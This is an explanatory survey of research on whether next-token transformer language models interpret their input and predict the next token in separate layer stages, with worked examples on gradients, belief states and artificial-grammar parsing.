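# Whether next-token language models interpret their input and predict the next token in separate stages across layers

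## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

A next-token language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT, Claude and Llama are examples. In pretraining, the longest phase of training, the model runs over a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The model is scored only on this probability, and the text has no labels showing which of two senses a word has or what a pronoun refers to.

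Yet what comes next in a text often depends on such things. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence in which the word "flowers" follows a list of roses, dahlias and peonies. A model that predicts "flowers" there has probably learned something about what the three words have in common. So a model trained only on prediction seems to learn something about meaning too, and at each point in a text it has to both represent what the text means so far and predict what comes next.

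A transformer language model is a stack of layers, usually between 12 and about 100, with text entering at the bottom and probabilities for the next token leaving at the top. It is not obvious that the lower layers work out the text's meaning and the upper layers turn it into a prediction, though that is a natural guess. Nor is it obvious that the training objective gives any reason for this division.

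Some philosophers would object to the word "interpret". *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes their argument that much cruder models perform the same training task by counting which words follow which, so success at it is no sign of meaning. The paper replies that the vectors inside language models also work well in many other tasks that depend on meaning, and that the models become sensitive to linguistic features that nobody marked in the data. The question about layers requires only a modest sense of the word, in which a model interprets its input to the extent that its internal vectors represent properties of the text read so far, such as word sense, grammatical role or reference, in a form that later computation can use.

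### From a sentence to a probability

If each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "She sat on the river bank and" has seven positions. The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector for "bank" is the same here as it would be in a sentence about a robbery. The model also encodes each token's position, either at this point or inside the layers.

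From here on each position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Every layer contains two components, attention and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), and both add their output to that vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ. Addition has a consequence that matters later. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until some other layer removes it, and different layers can use different directions of the same vector for different purposes. A single hidden state can therefore hold the current token, facts about its neighbours and a half-formed prediction,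 all at once.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each attention head (a layer has several, working in parallel) computes three vectors from the state at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the head multiplies the query at "bank" with the key at every position up to and including "bank", and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. If the key at "river" matches the query well, most of the information the head adds to "bank" comes from "river". The MLP then works on each position alone, and could, for instance, turn the combination of "river" and "bank" into a direction that represents the side of a river.

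In a next-token model, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, a limit on interpretation that human readers do not have. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, use the opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". "It" refers to the chicken if the next words are "was too tired" and to the road if they are "was too wide". The model computes the state at "it" before either ending arrives and does not revise that state later. Some of the interpretation of "it" therefore has to happen at the position of "tired" or "wide", using the states from earlier positions.

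After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose only four tokens could follow "and": "watched", "read", "ate" and "opened", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 (the numbers are from a worked example by Jurafsky and Martin). Their probabilities are then 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

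Training then compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token is "watched", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "opened", the loss is about 2.5. When the token is "watched", the error signal at the top of the network pushes the score of "watched" up with a strength of 0.56 (1 − 0.44) and pushes the other three scores down with strengths of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These four numbers are the only feedback at this position. Backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, carries them down through the layers, and any representation of riverbanks in the middle of the network was learned from signals like these.

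### Two jobs for one vector

The model makes a prediction at all seven positions, and the hidden states at each of them have a further use. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, describe the two roles exactly. The state at position i after some layer is a step towards the prediction of token i+1. It is also the source of the keys and values through which all later positions read position i. The training signal splits in the same way:

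signal through position i = gradient of the loss at i + sum of the gradients of the losses at all later positions.

They call the first term prediction and the second state. In the example, the token after "bank" is "and", and knowing which kind of bank it is hardly helps to predict that token. Knowing the kind of bank helps a good deal one position later, when the model has to predict what someone might do after sitting there. The pressure to represent the river sense at "bank" would then come mostly from the second term.

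The output of the last layer affects only the prediction at its own position, because no further layer computes keys and values from it. At every earlier layer, one vector is used both for that prediction and for computing the keys and values that later positions attend to. Monea and colleagues hypothesise that these two uses compete for the vector.

An earlier study suggests that they may not compete much in small models. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways a state could become useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to the prediction there but useful at later positions. In "breadcrumbs", the features that serve the present prediction happen to be the ones that later positions need. To tell the two apart, they trained models "myopically", removing the second term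 of the sum above so that no position received any signal from later losses.

They first tested this on an artificial task in which the right answer at a position was either the number just received or, at random, a sum of sines of the ten numbers before it. A two-layer transformer can do this well only if it computes each sine as the number arrives, before the sine is needed. With ordinary training the model did so. When sums came up 30 per cent of the time, its scaled loss was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. On natural text, myopic training made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, only slightly worse, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In the larger Pythia 2.8B the harm was no longer negligible. Predicting the next token and preparing for later ones can therefore conflict, and the conflict seems to grow with model size, but much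 of the time the same features serve both.

The two jobs do not correspond exactly to interpretation and prediction. Predicting well at "and" requires interpreting the words before it, and the keys and values at a position may carry predictions about later text as well as information about earlier text. The state job makes it useful to keep a record of the text at each position, but it does not determine which layers should produce that record.

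### Four senses of "separate"

An interpretive stage is a span of layers that mainly represents the text read so far, and a predictive stage is a span that mainly turns that representation into next-token scores. Since models differ in their number of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the stack, so layer 8 of 12 and layer 32 of 48 are both at 67 per cent. The claim that the two stages are separate can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

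Interpretation and prediction may be separate in order, with one coming first. If interpretation comes first, properties of the text should become readable from the hidden states at a depth where the next-token guess is still poor. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) report something like this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a chosen property from hidden states, to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in a sentence about a river and one about a robbery. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where next-token guesses read off the same states were still very uncertain. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found a similar arrangement in transformers trained on an artificial grammar, with the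 most abstract grammatical information in the middle layers and the later half refining the prediction. Separation in order would be less likely if good guesses appeared as early as the properties they depend on, or if the model still computed basic facts about its input in the last few layers.

Separation in format means that the model encodes the two kinds of content differently. A sharp change in the layout of hidden states at some depth would support it, especially if a fixed method of reading them worked on one side of the change and failed on the other. The evidence for separation would be weak if one method worked about equally well at every depth, or if the layout changed gradually. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) found a fairly abrupt change near the top of an ordinary 12-layer transformer. A probe for the previous token had an error of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98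 at layer 12, so that token had become much harder to recover just as the prediction took shape. Format also complicates the evidence on order. A next-token guess that looks poor in the middle layers may be absent there, or present in a form that the final unembedding cannot read.

The third sense, causal role, concerns the effect of removing layers. If the stages have different roles, ablation (removing a component to see what changes) should harm one function and spare the other. This can be tested in only one direction, because the predictive layers depend on the output of the interpretive layers, so damage to early layers should harm both functions. The useful test is to remove late layers and check whether next-token prediction gets worse while the representation of the text stays usable. Equal harm to both would count against a difference in role. No harm to either is hard to interpret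 because, as *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work, later layers can make up for the loss of earlier ones.

Finally, the two functions may use different parts, such as different attention heads, neurons or sets of weights. Components that matter to one function and hardly at all to the other would be evidence for this, and components that matter to both would be evidence against it. Layers in an ordinary transformer do not share weights, so a clean division by depth would also divide the parts. But the parts can be separate without a division by depth. Kim built a model with one tower of layers for storing context and another for predicting, in which each predicting layer reads the storing layer at the same depth. The towers are separate by construction, but both operate at every depth. In a second version, every predicting layer reads only the final output of the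 storing tower, so storing must also finish before predicting starts.

### The rival view: iterative refinement

The main alternative to stages is that all layers do the same kind of work. On this view, the model forms a rough prediction of the next token early on, and each layer adjusts it slightly toward the final one. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that a model refines its prediction from layer to layer and often reaches its final prediction in the lower layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a version called "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers favour common tokens because they lack information about the context, and later layers replace most of these with tokens that fit the context.

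Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, supply the theoretical argument, which they take over from work on image classifiers. Because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, one can approximate the final loss by starting from the loss at some layer i and adding a term for every layer after it:

final loss ≈ loss at layer i + sum over later layers of (update · gradient of the loss).

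The dot product of a layer's update with the gradient of the loss is negative when the update points in a direction that lowers the loss. Training lowers the sum of these dot products across layers, and the easiest way to do that is to make every layer's term negative. In a test on Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, the update at every layer pointed against the gradient at least 95 per cent of the time.

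The alignment was slight, however. The cosine between update and gradient never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would give in a space of eight million dimensions, but it leaves over 99 per cent of the update's squared length in directions that, to first order, do not change the loss. Every layer helps prediction a little, but most of what a layer does could still be something else. The finding rules out a strict version of the staged view, in which the lower layers contribute nothing to prediction, but it does not distinguish a looser version from steady refinement.

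The way the next-token guess improves across layers would help distinguish gradual refinement from separate stages. If the layers only refine the guess, it should improve at a fairly even pace from the first layers onward, with no depth at which the kind of work changes. If there are stages, the guess should stay poor for many layers while the model accumulates information about the text, and then improve quickly. A mixture is possible and may be the most likely outcome. Lad and colleagues, who contrast iterative refinement with specialised circuits, hypothesise four stages, with gradual refinement inside some of them.

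### Causal and masked training

The question concerns causal language modelling (CLM), in which the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. CLM is usually compared with masked language modelling (MLM), the method used to train BERT, an influential model from 2018. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook's chapter on masked models that MLM hides a word in the middle of a text and the model learns to predict it from the words on both sides. In some versions, a wrong token replaces the right one. In "She sat on the bank of the river", only a masked model can use "river" to interpret "bank" at the position of "bank" itself. A masked model also predicts the token at the same position, whereas a causal model starts each position with one token and must end with scores for the next. Jurafsky and Martin write that the residual stream of a causal model represents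 the current token in the early layers and usually the following one in the highest layers, because the model is trained to predict the next token at its output. If transformers trained by either method divided their layers in the same way, next-token prediction would probably not be the reason for the division.

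## Theory: what next-token training asks of each layer

Training scores a language model only at its output. If the objective leads the layers to divide their work, it must do so through the signal that each layer receives from those scores. The signal at the last layer differs in kind from the signal at every earlier layer.

### How the loss reaches a hidden state

A two-layer transformer reading the three-token text "river bank and" predicts the next token at each position, so there are three losses. L1 is the loss at "river", where the correct next token is "bank". L2 is the loss at "bank", where the correct next token is "and". L3 is the loss at "and", where the correct next token is whatever follows. Training lowers the sum of the three.

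The layer-2 state at "river" feeds only into the unembedding, so changing it would change L1 but not L2 or L3. (When a model generates text, its chosen token becomes the next input, but in pretraining the next input always comes from the text.) Let g1 be the gradient of L1 with respect to the layer-2 state at "river", and define g2 and g3 similarly for "bank" and "and". These three gradients are the only training signal the layer-2 states receive.

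The layer-1 state at "river" has more uses. Layer 2 builds on it at "river" itself, and also computes a key and a value from it, which "bank" and "and" can read. By the chain rule, the signals at layer 1 are

signal at "river" = J(1→1) g1 + J(1→2) g2 + J(1→3) g3

signal at "bank" = J(2→2) g2 + J(2→3) g3

signal at "and" = J(3→3) g3

where the matrix J(s→t) carries a gradient back from the layer-2 state at position t to the layer-1 state at position s. If attention at "and" ignores "river", J(1→3) is close to zero. The pattern holds for any number of layers and tokens. Below the last layer, the signal at position t is a sum over the losses at t and at every later position, and at the last layer only the loss at t remains.

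Training therefore shapes the last layer's output only for prediction. It doesn't reward that layer for computing or keeping a feature at "river" that would help only later positions. This is a separation in causal role, though a very limited one. Kim found that previous-token information is abruptly lost in the last two layers of a 12-layer transformer, which fits this argument. So does the practice of letting prompt tokens skip upper layers when their predictions aren't needed.

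The last layer can still interpret its input, even though its output serves only the current prediction. It can attend to earlier tokens and infer something about them if that prediction depends on it. Its key and value matrices act on the states from the layer below, and later positions can also use the resulting keys and values.

The derivation also does not imply a sharp boundary at earlier layers. With n layers still to come, a state can affect the loss k positions later through C(n+k−1, k) routes, because each layer can move information forward by any number of positions or leave it in place. For a loss ten positions ahead, there are 66 routes with three layers to come, 11 with two, 1 with one and none after the last. The count is a poor guide to the size of the signal, since a single route through a strong attention head may matter more than dozens of weak ones. But a state has no route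 to later losses only after the last layer.

The signal from the present prediction reaches every layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so J(1→1) contains the identity matrix, and layer 1 receives g1 in full, along with any other gradient from the layers above. Training therefore directly pushes even the lowest layers to improve the prediction at their own position, as one would expect under the iterative refinement view.

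Monea and colleagues compared the size of the gradient from the loss k tokens ahead with that from the present loss, for k up to 512. When they gave each token one slot for the record and another for the prediction, the record slot received relatively more gradient from later losses than a position in an ordinary transformer did, at every distance. Because they pooled the parameters of all layers, the measurement cannot show at which layers the balance between present and later losses shifts.

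### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Only the loss terms from later positions can reward pre-caching, since breadcrumbs already help the current prediction. That reward can be strong even when most of the stored values are never used. In the hardest version of an artificial task designed by Wu and colleagues, the model needed the sines of earlier numbers at only 1 per cent of positions, so about nine sines in ten never became useful. Ordinary training still taught the two-layer model to compute them, and it reached a scaled loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. This very small model therefore separates the two steps in order, computing sines in the first layer and retrieving earlier ones in the second.

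On natural language the effect was much weaker. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters from scratch on texts of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading earlier states from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. About 94 per cent of the benefit of context therefore remains when no position is trained to help later ones. The third row shows how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction. A model trained only for that prediction, but supplied with good earlier states, has a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

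The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text and fell behind as the text grew longer. In the Pythia runs, the gap grew with model size. Those runs may understate the gap, because they started from models that had already gone through ordinary pretraining and learned any pre-caching that comes from it.

A later test found a larger effect and another source of seemingly useless features. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient around a chosen state into three parts that sum to the full gradient. The direct part comes from the prediction at that position, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the state. The third part, "circuit sharing", bypasses the state. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns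 because it is useful at one position will also appear at others where it has no use.

Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories and found that myopic training raised the loss substantially, from 2.53 to 3.29. This result is hard to compare directly with that of Wu and colleagues, because the models and texts differ and because Rofin and colleagues also stopped the later losses from updating the matrices that produce the keys and values, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. Even so, probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations from the myopic models about as well as from the ordinary ones. The feature that did depend on pre-caching was a token's position in the original story.

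So a good deal of what one would call interpretation, at least simple syntax, develops because it helps predict the very next token. Both interpretation and prediction are therefore needed at the present position, which weakens the explanation that layers divide into stages because interpretation is needed for later positions and prediction for the present one.

The same authors also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where some squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next. Probes could still read those squares, but less well than the relevant ones, and the gap grew with depth. The direct signal had no measurable influence on how well the model learned the irrelevant squares (a 95 per cent interval from −4.69 to 2.74, in the authors' units), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) both helped. The gradient argument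 would suggest a growing gap if the present prediction matters more in the upper layers. However, the trend across layers shows no evident break.

Retraining a full-sized model, Gemma 2 2B, would have taken too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear readout of tokens up to five places ahead, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation for that kind of look-ahead. The comparison covers only the finished model, and the result may have been different earlier in training.

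How much a model prepares for later tokens probably depends on what its training data require. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the computation before an output contains about later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, the information about later tokens stayed comparatively high, even in models trained only to predict the next token. Breadcrumbs could therefore be the usual case even though researchers have traced individual instances of planning in larger models.

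### Belief states

A separate line of theory starts from the data, rather than from what training rewards, and works out what any perfect predictor has to know. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer which part of the cycle comes next. The belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the three possibilities.

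Each new token updates the belief by Bayes' rule. In matrix form,

new belief = old belief × T(x), rescaled to sum to one,

where T(x) holds the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while producing token x. Three different beliefs in this process give the same prediction for the next token:

| Text so far | Belief that the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit is next | Chance of a 0 next | If a 0 does come, the token after it |
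|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 with probability 2/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | certainly 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | certainly 1 |

After "01" the observer knows that the random digit is next. After "10", either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed. The best prediction after either context is even odds, but if the next token is 0, the best predictions for the token after it are opposite. A network that reads one token at a time and carries forward only its current prediction would lose the information needed to distinguish the two contexts, so a perfect predictor has to keep more than the next-token distribution.

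That conclusion needs a qualification for transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a next-token predictor can be perfect even if the vector entering its output head is not a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition that attention lets the model look up past tokens as needed, which removes the pressure to compress the past into one vector at every step. It also shows that the final hidden state must be a belief state if training adds the requirement that this state and the next token together suffice to predict the next final hidden state. Ordinary next-token training has no such requirement, and by the gradient argument it does not push the last layer to meet it.

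The information must still be stored at lower layers or be recoverable from them, and Shai and colleagues looked for it. They trained small transformers on sources with known hidden states and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief about the hidden state. For a three-state source whose beliefs imply different next-token predictions, the map recovered the beliefs from the final layer. They then used a source that produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction, and the map failed to recover the beliefs from the final layer.

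The linear map also failed at every other single layer, and worked only on the states of all layers joined together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the model had learned something beyond the next token. The distinctions missing from the final layer are consistent with a predictive stage that drops information it does not need. But if an interpretive stage had finished before prediction began, we would expect the full belief to be readable at some single layer, and it was not. This evidence against a completed interpretive stage is less certain than the evidence for a predictive one, because a linear map can miss information that the network stores in another form.

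Sources with a handful of states are also much simpler than natural language, where a full belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) narrowed this gap by hiding a variable with known dynamics in text that reads naturally. A linear map from the best single layer explained about half the variance in the correct beliefs (R² = 0.49). It identified the true hidden state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer.

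Training may also fail to produce information about the future that the model needs. Hu and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a model reads a list of connections describing several paths out of one node, and must write down the path to a given goal. During training the model sees the correct earlier steps, and after the first step each node has only one way onward, so the model soon learns to predict the later steps by following the connections. The losses on those steps then carry almost no signal back to the first step, which is the only one where the model has to work out the route, and it guesses among the paths there. Later losses therefore train the model to prepare for future tokens only while those losses remain high.

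### The information bottleneck

The theory of the information bottleneck offers another reason to expect stages. It describes a good representation Z of an input X as one that keeps what is relevant to the output Y and discards the rest, or in symbols, one that makes

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

as large as possible. Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the price of keeping irrelevant detail. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that the successive layers of a network move towards this optimum. On that account a language model should gradually lose information about the text it has read and gain information about the next token, which would be a separation in order, with the two processes possibly overlapping.

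Part of the argument is a theorem. Each layer computes its states only from those of the layer below, so once the states at all positions in a layer have together lost a fact about the input, no later layer can recover it.

The theorem does not apply to a single position, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) point out in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. The next state at "bank" depends on the states at "river" and "She" as well as on the present state at "bank". If the state at "bank" loses information about "river" at layer 5, attention can restore it at layer 9. In a masked model, but not in a causal one, Voita and colleagues found that information about a token fell and then rose again at that token's own position. A causal model has less opportunity for this recovery because the states before "bank" are computed without that word, so they can usually supply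 only what the context suggests about it. Therefore, if a probe finds less information about earlier words at one position, that does not show that the model has lost it, and a rise in the upper layers does not show that interpretation has restarted from nothing.

The other part of the argument, that layers should discard what is irrelevant, has weaker support. The cross-entropy loss has no term like β · I(Z; X) to directly penalize keeping useless detail, and the residual stream preserves whatever no layer removes. In the artificial task of Wu and colleagues, the sine of the current number was still readable in the final state, although the output matrix did not use it for the prediction. Discarding can still help indirectly if old content takes up space needed for the prediction.

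Strictly speaking, a transformer may keep all the information in its prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states, from which one could in principle recover the prompt. If so, the decline towards the top of a model is in how easily a probe or a later layer can use that information.

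## Small transformers trained on artificial grammars

Researchers who train a transformer on an artificial grammar choose the grammar themselves, so they can write down its full hidden structure and calculate the best possible prediction of the next token, neither of which is possible for natural language. They can then compare each layer of the trained model with the steps of a known algorithm. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give this as their reason for using artificial grammars in *Physics of Language Models*. They argue that explaining how a transformer solves a task requires knowing an algorithm that solves it, and that for most of what large language models do, no algorithm was known other than the models themselves.

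A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a short sequence of others. Generation starts from a root symbol and applies rules until only tokens remain. The replaced symbols, such as "noun phrase" in a grammar of English, never appear in the text. The replacements form a tree, and the tokens that descend from one hidden symbol form a constituent. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability.

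The standard method for working backwards from tokens to the tree is the inside-outside algorithm, which Baker published in 1979. It makes two passes. The inside pass goes up from the tokens and computes, for every stretch of text and every hidden symbol,

inside weight = probability of this stretch, given the symbol.

The outside pass comes back down from the root and computes

outside weight = probability of the rest of the sentence together with this symbol in this place.

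If a token is missing, the outside weights at its position give the best possible prediction of it.

### A parse by hand

Take a grammar with three tokens, a, b and c, and these rules:

- S becomes X Y, always.
- X becomes "a b" or "c c a", with probability 1/2 each.
- Y becomes "b a" or "a b c", with probability 1/2 each.

The grammar produces exactly two five-token sentences, "a b a b c" and "c c a b a", and they are equally likely. In both, the last token follows "a b". It is c if the last three tokens form a Y, and a if the last two do. A predictor given all of "a b a b" can determine that c comes next, but one given only the last two tokens, "a b", can do no better than even odds.

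The inside pass starts by giving each of the three possible last tokens a weight of 1/3. It then finds five possible constituents:

| Stretch | Symbol | Inside weight | Outside weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens 1–2, "a b" | X | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| tokens 2–3, "b a" | Y | 1/2 | 0 |
| tokens 3–4, "a b" | X | 1/2 | 0 |
| tokens 3–5, "a b ?" | Y | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| tokens 4–5, "b ?" | Y | 1/6 | 0 |

After the inside pass, the two candidates for the final Y are tied at 1/6. The outside pass starts at S, which covers all five tokens with weight 1 and must consist of an X followed by a Y. A Y on tokens 3–5 needs an X on tokens 1–2. That X has an inside weight of 1/2, so the Y has an outside weight of 1/2. A Y on tokens 4–5 would need an X covering "a b a", but no rule produces one, so its outside weight is 0. One step further down, "c" gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and "a" gets 0. After rescaling, "c" has a probability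 of 1. For a sentence that began "c c a b", the same steps would give "a".

The outside weights are products that contain inside weights, so the algorithm has to build the constituents before it can carry context back down. The structure of the data would therefore explain why a transformer that carried out these steps layer by layer did them in order. However, the inside pass corresponds only roughly to interpretation, and the outside pass only roughly to prediction. In the example, the outside pass ruled out the false Y, which is part of interpretation.

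### Varying trees

Parley looked for this order in transformers trained on the varying-tree Random Hierarchy Model, a family of random grammars from *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026). The grammar had three levels of rules and eight possible symbols at each level. Each symbol could become one of 2 pairs or one of 16 triples, with an equal chance of becoming a pair or a triple. A parameter f, here 1/4, sets the share of possible pairs and triples that are grammatical. It also controls ambiguity, because a grammatical pair or triple can appear by accident across the boundary between two constituents. Sentences had between 8 and 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The shape with only triples allows about 10^16 sentences, too many to memorise.

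The models were GPT-2-style transformers with 6 or 12 layers, trained to predict the last token of a sentence from all the tokens before it. Parley tested them on sentences built only from triples. Such sentences make up about one in 8,000 of the varied training sentences.

The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate most of their heights in advance. Suppose that a model uses only the two tokens before the gap. If every constituent is a triple, then on average 8 × 1/4 = 2 of the eight tokens complete a grammatical triple. Choosing between two equally likely tokens costs ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the ending might also be a pair, another two tokens on average complete a pair with the last known token. Four separate candidates would cost ln 4, or 1.39. But a token that completes a triple has a 1/4 chance of completing a pair as well,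 and such a token is twice as likely as the others, which lowers the loss by 1/4 × ln 2, or 0.17. The result is

0.69 + (1 − 1/4) × 0.69 = 0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21 nats.

The extra 0.52 comes from not distinguishing a pair from a triple at the end of the sentence. For the later steps, Parley uses a formula for the average number of possible last tokens that remain after the model learns another level of rules. With these settings, this average falls from 2 to 1.42 and then to 1.30.

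| What the model uses | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a uniform guess) | 2.08 |
| The two preceding tokens | 1.21 |
| The same, and that the ending is a triple | 0.69 |
| The rules that cover the last nine positions | 0.35 |
| All the rules | 0.26 |

These steps occur over the course of training, so they do not imply stages across layers. They may also depend on the grammar. In *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), small transformers lowered their loss on all parts of a grammar in parallel.

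Parley trained linear probes on the hidden states at four points in training, one for each step in the loss. Some probes read a hidden symbol at the last token of its constituent. The symbol above the second-last triple became readable first. A model needs this symbol to recognise that the sentence ends in triples. The symbol above the preceding triple came next, and the symbol covering the first nine tokens came last, as the loss approached its minimum. In the finished 6-layer and 12-layer models, accuracy for this last and most abstract symbol levelled off at about the middle layer. Because this boundary stayed about halfway through the layers when their number doubled, it does not seem to mark a fixed number of steps required for parsing.

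Other probes predicted the missing last token from the activations at the final position. Early in training, when the model used only nearby tokens, the probes' loss reached its final value after a few layers. In the finished models, the loss kept falling through the second half of the network and reached the best possible value only near the top. The curve was roughly the same for test sentences with other tree shapes.

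This is good evidence that interpretation comes before prediction. Parley trained a new probe at every layer, so the poor predictions in the middle layers are not just due to a format that the final unembedding can't read, although a linear probe could still miss a more complicated code. There is also some evidence about causal role, because reading the last token at layer 6 of 12 amounts to removing the top six layers and training a new output layer. Doing so makes the prediction worse but leaves the abstract symbol readable. This does not show that the upper layers use the symbol, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* found different causal roles for signals that probes could read equally well.

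Parley's probes had an easier target than Shai and colleagues, who could not recover their model's full belief state from any single layer. The two results therefore need not conflict. Each pair or triple in this grammar has only one possible parent, so the probes had to recover a single symbol above a known constituent rather than a set of probabilities.

### Fixed trees

Parley also trained a three-layer transformer on sentences with a fixed tree, in which every symbol becomes a triple. The two-part division did not appear, although the objective was the same. The best prediction possible with one level of rules was readable after the first layer, the best with two levels after the second, and the best with all three after the third. By the formula above, the loss would fall from 0.69 after the first layer to 0.35 after the second and 0.26 after the third. This is close to iterative refinement,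 since each layer resolved one more level of the tree and immediately improved the prediction.

This is probably because a fixed tree removes the question of where constituents begin and end. The last three tokens always form a triple, so a model can use their statistics at once and narrow the options later with wider context. When the tree's shape varies, the same local evidence can mislead the model until it has parsed more of the sentence. Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, also used fixed trees, but with a transformer that reads text in both directions. They too found that successive layers reconstructed correlations over increasingly long distances, one level of the hierarchy after another.

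If this explanation is right, next-token prediction divides a network into an interpretive half and a predictive half only if the data also make early predictions unreliable. Natural language often does this, for example when the noun nearest a verb is not its subject. But much natural text can be predicted from a few neighbouring words, so a language model might need two stages for some tokens and hardly need them for others.

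The two models differ in depth as well as in data, which weakens the comparison. A three-layer network has few layers to divide into two stages, so a 12-layer network trained on fixed trees would be a better control. Parley did try the opposite control, training three-layer models on varying trees. These never reached the best possible loss, even with wider layers, other training settings and about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers may be the minimum. Six trained more reliably, and twelve brought no further gain. Varying trees therefore seem to require more depth, as expected if the model has to pass information down the tree as well as up. Parley tested only the two extremes, so it is unknown how much the trees must vary to produce the division.

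Another limit is that Parley trained the models to predict only the last token. The states at earlier positions were therefore trained only to store information for that prediction, and the final position had no later positions to store information for. In the terms of Monea and colleagues, the state job and the prediction job fall to different positions, so no single vector has to do both. A model might divide its layers less cleanly if, at position 9, it had to both predict the tenth token and store the symbol for the first nine.

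### Training on every token

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models in the standard way, with a prediction at every position. Their hardest grammars had seven levels with only three symbols at each level below the root, which made them very ambiguous. A typical string had about 250 tokens, and checking whether it is grammatical generally takes dynamic programming (solving small sub-problems and combining the stored answers), even for someone who knows the rules. The main model was the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, and was trained on 4.9 billion tokens. Its training data did not include the hidden symbols.

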